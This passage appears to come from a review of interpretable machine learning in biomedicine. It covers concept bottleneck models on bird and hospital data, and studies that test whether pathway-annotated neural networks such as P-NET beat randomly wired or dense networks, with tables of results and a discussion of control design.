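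They tested the models on hospital records and on the bird photographs that Wang and colleagues used. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using concepts such as "severe fever". In the table, λ is the weight of the concept loss in joint training, and a concept prediction counts as correct only if every concept is right.

| Model | Birds: concepts | Birds: species | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: score |
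|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Yes-or-no concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

With λ at 0.01, the bird model identified species more accurately than any other model in the table, but it almost never got all the concepts right. The sequential model came within half a percentage point of its species accuracy and predicted the concepts far more accurately.

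The researchers also corrected the concepts by hand, as a doctor might after noticing a mistake. As expected, this improved the predictions of the models with yes-or-no concepts. It made the jointly trained models worse, because replacing a probability with 0 or 1 also erased the code it carried.

A third change deals with information missing from the list of concepts. The researchers add unnamed yes-or-no units as a sidechannel, and a small extra network lets users make predictions without it. They measure how much the named concepts contribute with a completeness score:

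C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I(y; c) is how much information the concepts c provide about the outcome y, and I(y; c, x) is how much the concepts and the input x provide together. A score of 1 means the input adds no information about y once the concepts are known. When the researchers deliberately left out concepts, the sidechannel recovered the lost accuracy, and correcting the remaining concepts by hand still worked.

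These changes slow training. On the hospital data, one pass took 24 seconds for the models that use probabilities, 173 seconds for the sequential model and 309 seconds when the sidechannel was added. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how much unintended information the concept values contain, which could help developers decide whether a model needs such changes.

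Yes-or-no values prevent the code, but they do not guarantee that a unit detects the concept it is named after. In the bird data, every picture of a species had the same concept labels, based on a majority vote. A network could therefore recognise a raven by its head and infer that it has black wings. The sequential model predicted concepts and species with nearly equal accuracy, which fits this explanation but would also fit a network that examined every feature. Covering the wings in the pictures and checking whether the "black wings" unit changes would help distinguish the two.

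## Whether the ontology or the sparsity does the work

Wiring a network to an ontology gives its hidden units names and removes most of its connections, often more than 97%. P-NET predicted better than dense networks in a study by Elmarakeby and colleagues, but either the ontology or the sparsity could explain the improvement. If a network with meaningless connections predicted just as well, P-NET's accuracy would not be evidence that its pathways describe the disease.

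### How removing connections can help by itself

Suppose an outcome equals 2F plus noise, where F is the activity of some process in the cell, and F and the noise each have a variance of 1. Nobody can measure F directly, but some genes measure it with an error, also of variance 1. A researcher has 200 patients and predicts the outcome from k genes by ordinary linear regression. If m of those genes measure F, the others are unrelated to it, and everything follows a normal distribution, the expected squared error on new patients is

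(1 + 4/(m + 1)) × (1 + k/(199 − k))

The left bracket is the error that would remain with unlimited patients, and the right bracket is the error added by estimating k weights from only 200 patients.

| Genes in the model | Error if all 100 genes measure F | Error if only 20 genes measure F |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| 20 chosen at random | 1.32 | 2.13 |
| 20 chosen by experts who know which ones measure F | 1.32 | 1.32 |

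If all 100 genes measure F, using any 20 of them cuts the error by more than a third, and experts cannot improve on a random choice. If only 20 genes measure F, a random choice helps slightly and expert knowledge helps a lot. The benefit of using fewer genes also depends on the number of patients. With 2,000 patients and 100 informative genes, using only 20 of the genes instead of all of them would raise the error from 1.09 to 1.20.

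Genes that work together tend to have expression levels that rise and fall together, so real data may be closer to the case in which any 20 genes are enough. An ontology-shaped network drops connections rather than genes, but it too has fewer weights to estimate. Selby and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the network can represent fewer functions but generalises better. Sparse random wiring involves much the same trade-off.

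Separating the effect of the ontology from the effect of sparsity takes three networks: a dense one, a randomly wired one and an ontology-shaped one. The gap between the dense and randomly wired networks measures the effect of sparsity, and the gap between the randomly wired and ontology-shaped networks measures the effect of the ontology's annotations.

### What a randomised ontology should keep

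Researchers can randomise an ontology's links between genes and pathways in several ways. The randomised ontology has as many connections as the real one, but matching the total is not enough for a fair comparison. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks wired like a fly's visual system, warns that other properties, such as the number of connections each node has, can change the conclusion.

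| Method | Genes per pathway | Pathways per gene | Overlap between pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw random genes for each pathway | Same | Evened out | Lost |
| Swap the ends of pairs of links | Same | Same | Mostly lost |
| Shuffle the gene names | Same | Same numbers, on different genes | Same |

Drawing random genes is the simplest method, but it removes the difference between heavily and lightly annotated genes. P-NET's 8,661 genes with pathway annotations have 103,351 links to pathways. The mean is about 12 links per gene, but the median is six because some genes have a great many. After a random draw, most genes would have between 8 and 16 links, so well-studied genes would lose their extra routes to the output and little-studied genes would gain some.

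In *Interpretable deep learning architectures for improving drug response prediction performance*, Li, Hostallero and Emad (2023) tested four models that predict how 959 cancer cell lines respond to drugs, and compared real pathways with random ones of the same sizes. For drugs not seen in training, most of the model versions that used each drug's target genes did better with real pathways. But this comparison had a different problem, because 230 of the 332 real pathways contained more drug targets than their random counterparts. The random pathways therefore carried less information about the drugs, which could explain the difference. A fairer control would give each random pathway as many drug targets as the real one.

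For cell lines that were not in the training data, real pathways changed the performance of three models by no more than 2% in either direction. The fourth, ConsDeepSignaling, gained up to 15% but was still the least accurate.

Even a fair control can be uninformative if the model makes little use of the genes. Li and colleagues also used each drug's average response as the prediction for every cell line. Within a cell line, these predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.871 with the measured responses, compared with 0.857 for PathDNN, a network with a layer of real pathways. By this measure, PathDNN had learned very little about differences between cells, so using random pathways instead could hardly make it worse at predicting them.

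### Fifteen models with real and random pathways

The broadest comparison is *Sparsity is All You Need*, which Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues published in 2025. They searched the literature for neural networks built on pathway annotations and selected 20, dated 2018 to 2024. Two had no code in their repositories and three lacked the necessary data, leaving 15. Most of these predict something about cancer, such as survival or recurrence. The annotations come mainly from Reactome and KEGG. Only PINNet, which detects Alzheimer's disease, also uses the Gene Ontology, so the results are less direct evidence about deep Gene Ontology networks such as DCell.

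For networks with masked connections, the researchers kept the size of each pathway and drew its genes at random. For models that turn the pathways into graphs or images, they randomised the links in the graph or the genes in the image. They trained each version 20 times, each time on a new random 80% of the samples, and tested it on the rest. The real and randomised versions used the same settings, which either came from the original developers or were the best ones for the real pathways, so any advantage from tuning went to the real pathways.

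None of the 15 models did significantly better with real pathways, and PathDNN, DeepKEGG and MPVNN did significantly worse. The table shows these three and some of the others. R² is the share of the variation a model explains, and the C-index is the chance that it correctly predicts which of two patients survives longer.

| Model | Prediction | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
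| PathDNN | Response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| P-NET | Type of prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.896 |
| BINN | Disease type from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |

The three significant differences are small, and the tests overstate the evidence for them because they treat the 20 runs as independent, when any two of the training sets share about 80% of their patients. DeepKEGG's figure is an average over six cancers, and bladder cancer accounts for about four fifths of the difference.

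MPVNN's average combines large differences in both directions. The model, which uses a single signalling pathway, did better with random links than with the real ones in six of ten cancers and worse in three. For colorectal cancer, the C-index was 0.651 with the real links and 0.746 with random ones. For liver cancer, it was 0.710 with the real links and 0.598 with random ones. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that a model with so few genes is sensitive to any change in its links.

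They also checked whether their original random pathways were unusually good by chance. For five models, they made 30 new sets of random pathways and trained on each set 20 times, and the original results were typical of the new ones. They then removed the most predictive genes step by step, in case a few strong markers had made the pathways redundant, but real and random pathways still performed about equally well.

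### What a non-significant difference leaves open

The tests found no significant difference between real and random pathways, but real pathways could still have raised the AUC of P-NET or PathGNN by 0.01. P-NET's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.021 across runs with real pathways and 0.024 with random ones. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in AUC from real pathways is −0.011 to 0.017. For PathGNN, it is about −0.03 to 0.05.

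To show that the versions are practically equal, researchers would have to choose beforehand the largest benefit they would consider negligible, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. P-NET would fail this test with a margin of 0.01 but pass with one of 0.02.

Across the 15 results, the average score was higher with real pathways in four models, higher with random ones in nine, and tied in two. Where the researchers tried several kinds of randomisation, this count uses the results from randomising the links between genes and pathways. In BINN and Pathformer, real pathways scored higher when the researchers also randomised the links among pathways, which would change the count to six models favouring real pathways and seven favouring random ones. Neither count shows a consistent benefit from real pathways, although some models could gain a little.

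In some designs, predictions also need not depend much on the annotations. PINNet has a second, fully connected branch that receives every gene, including those without annotations. Its prediction can bypass the pathways, so its identical scores are weak evidence about the pathways.

### Whether sparsity explains the accuracy

Caranzano and colleagues then asked whether pathways at least provide a good level of sparsity. They took five models and randomly removed between 60% and 99% of the possible connections, without preserving pathway sizes. (The main text gives these percentages as the share removed, but a formula in the appendix treats them as the share kept.) Real pathways typically remove 97 to 99% of possible connections, though only 59 to 67% for DeepKEGG's links to microRNAs.

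The sparsity level of the real pathways never performed better than the best random level, and it performed significantly worse in BINN and DeepKEGG. The researchers picked the best level after seeing the test results, which favours it, because one of several levels will usually do well by luck. They note that anyone looking for a model's best level should tune it on separate validation data.

The paper's title goes further than the comparison of real and random pathways supports. If networks built from either kind predict equally well, the annotations added little, but sparsity helped only if the sparse networks also beat dense ones. The evidence that they do is mixed. P-NET beat dense networks in the original study. When Glettig and colleagues repeated the prostate cancer task with a new version of P-NET, they described the sparse networks, including a randomly wired one, as performing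 similarly to a fully connected network and older methods. In most of the tests by Li and colleagues, a fully connected network did best. Where a dense network does as well or better, neither sparsity nor biology has improved accuracy.

### Studies that favour real annotations

The clearest recent evidence for real annotations comes from a study of blood proteins, *Prior knowledge informs graph neural networks to improve phenotype prediction from proteomics* (Ghosh Dastidar, Fridell and colleagues, 2025). It used data on nearly 37,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study, mainly to predict HbA1c, a blood marker of diabetes.

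Their model is a graph network with a node for each protein and each Gene Ontology set. Each set first collects the values of its proteins, and then each protein collects values from its sets, so proteins in the same set exchange information. A dense network then makes the prediction. For the control, the researchers shuffled the protein names before building the graph. This kept the graph's shape but gave each protein the wrong sets.

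The simplest version, which used one collection of Gene Ontology sets, beat its shuffled copy when trained on all the data, half of it (11,715 people) or a quarter (5,858 people). A larger version, which used two collections and also passed the original protein levels to its final layers, beat its shuffled copy on the smaller samples, but the two were nearly equal on the full data. The researchers conclude that a large model with plenty of data can make up for missing knowledge. The direct route for the protein levels may also have let the shuffled model bypass its useless graph.

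Wrong links may also harm graph networks more than masked networks. Training can switch off a bad link in a masked network by shrinking its weight, but not in a graph network, whose layers apply the same few weights to every link. However, when Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues masked the first layer of an ordinary network with Gene Ontology sets, it too beat its shuffled copy.

Shuffling the protein names does not show whether the biological content of the sets is responsible. Proteins linked to diabetes might have more annotations because biologists have studied them more. The real graph would then give these proteins more connections, and shuffling would move those connections to other proteins. A control that kept each protein's number of connections the same would rule out that number as the explanation.

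The researchers found a larger benefit when they had less data, but this pattern alone cannot explain why Caranzano and colleagues found none, because even the smallest blood-protein training set was larger than the dataset of every model Caranzano and colleagues tested except PathDNN. With only a few hundred patients, random variation between runs can hide a small benefit.

Findings on P-NET itself conflict. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 reusability report on P-NET by Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues as evidence that randomising the connections clearly reduces performance. Caranzano and colleagues found much smaller effects. P-NET's AUC fell from 0.899 to 0.896 when they randomised the links from genes to pathways, to 0.887 when they randomised the links among pathways, and to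 0.892 when they did both. Randomising both sets of links lowered the AUC less than randomising only those among pathways, so these differences could easily be noise. The studies may have used different randomisation methods or settings, and a rerun with identical data and controls would help resolve the conflict.

Kontolati and colleagues also tested a network on simulated data, where they knew the correct wiring. In the simulation, 1,600 plant genes affect four substances, which determine when a bud starts to grow. They gave the network the correct links but not the strength or shape of the effects. It beat ridge regression and a fully connected network when trained on fewer than 1,600 examples, but the fully connected network caught up as the data grew. This is consistent with correct knowledge helping when data are scarce. However, they did not compare the network with a randomly wired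 one, so sparsity could account for some of the gain.

### When a network without the hierarchy does better

There is less evidence on networks built on the Gene Ontology hierarchy. *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* (Crawford and Greene, 2020) reports that DCell predicted yeast growth about as well as an unconstrained network. As with DrugCell, the ontology provided names for the units with little or no loss of accuracy but did not improve the predictions.

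DeepGO predicts a protein's functions from its amino acid sequence, using a network that follows the dependencies between terms in the Gene Ontology hierarchy. Its developers later published a simpler network that ignored the hierarchy and outperformed DeepGO. Crawford and Greene take this as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

However, the newer network also used each protein's similarity to proteins with known functions. Similar sequences often have similar functions, so this information alone could have produced the improvement. To isolate the effect of the hierarchy, the developers would have to give both networks the same inputs. The case shows that better input data can matter more than building the ontology into the network.

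### Agreement about genes and about pathways

Caranzano and colleagues also argue that real pathways gave no clear advantage in interpretation. Of the 100 most important inputs in DeepKEGG, 21 were linked to tumours in a database when the network used real pathways, and 20 when it used random ones. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes had significantly higher importance scores than other genes with both real and random pathways. The importance rankings from the real and random versions correlated at 0.56 in BINN and 0.4 in PASNet.

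The two versions of DeepKEGG could have reached similar counts with different inputs. The counts are also hard to judge without knowing how many of the model's 2,200 or so inputs have known links to tumours. If a fifth of them do, a random list of 100 would contain about 20 linked inputs.

The correlations also need to be compared with those between training runs that use the same wiring, because Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that P-NET's importance scores vary between such runs. If two runs of PASNet with real pathways also had a correlation of 0.4, randomising the pathways would have had no effect on the explanation, whereas a correlation of 0.9 would mean that it had a large effect.

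More importantly, these comparisons concern genes, which keep their identity when researchers randomise the pathways. The signal from a gene that strongly predicts cancer can reach the output through a random unit as well as through a real one. The results are good evidence that a network doesn't need real pathways to find important genes, but they don't test what the pathway units represent.

A random unit has no biological meaning, so an explanation based on it can't be biologically right or wrong. *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies*, the BioVNN paper, argues that only a network with real groups of genes can represent actual pathways. Caranzano and colleagues accept a version of this argument for PathCNN, whose inputs are whole pathways, and call a comparison of its top features "meaningless". The same reasoning applies to the hidden pathway units of the other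 models.

Glettig and colleagues compared hidden units and found that importance scores were steadier across runs for some of P-NET's pathways than for the units of the randomly wired network, where importance was spread more evenly. But they do not make clear whether the random network kept the same connections in every run. If the connections changed each time, a given unit would have received input from different genes in each run, and its importance would have varied for that reason alone.

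In *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (2026), Caranzano and other researchers tested whether a unit with the right connections measures its pathway. They used one network, the teacher, to generate outcomes, and trained a second network, the student, to predict them. The student had the same wiring as the teacher, and the data contained no noise. The student predicted the outcomes perfectly but did not recover the teacher's weights or pathway values.

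Suppose a gene belongs to two pathways, and the prediction is the sum of the two pathway values. Giving the gene a weight of 1 in the first pathway and 0 in the second produces the same prediction as the reverse, so outcome data cannot determine which pathway the gene acts through. Correct annotations do not remove this ambiguity, because the gene does belong to both pathways.

The plant simulation by Kontolati and colleagues was more encouraging. They compared the network's four units with the simulated amounts of the substances, which they had not used in training. The absolute correlations were 0.93 for sucrose, 0.88 for auxin and 0.87 for cytokinins, but only 0.15 for strigolactones. Strigolactones had little effect on the simulated outcome, so representing them accurately would have done little to improve the network's predictions. Correct wiring can therefore help a unit track the quantity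 it is named after, but mainly when that quantity strongly affects the outcome.
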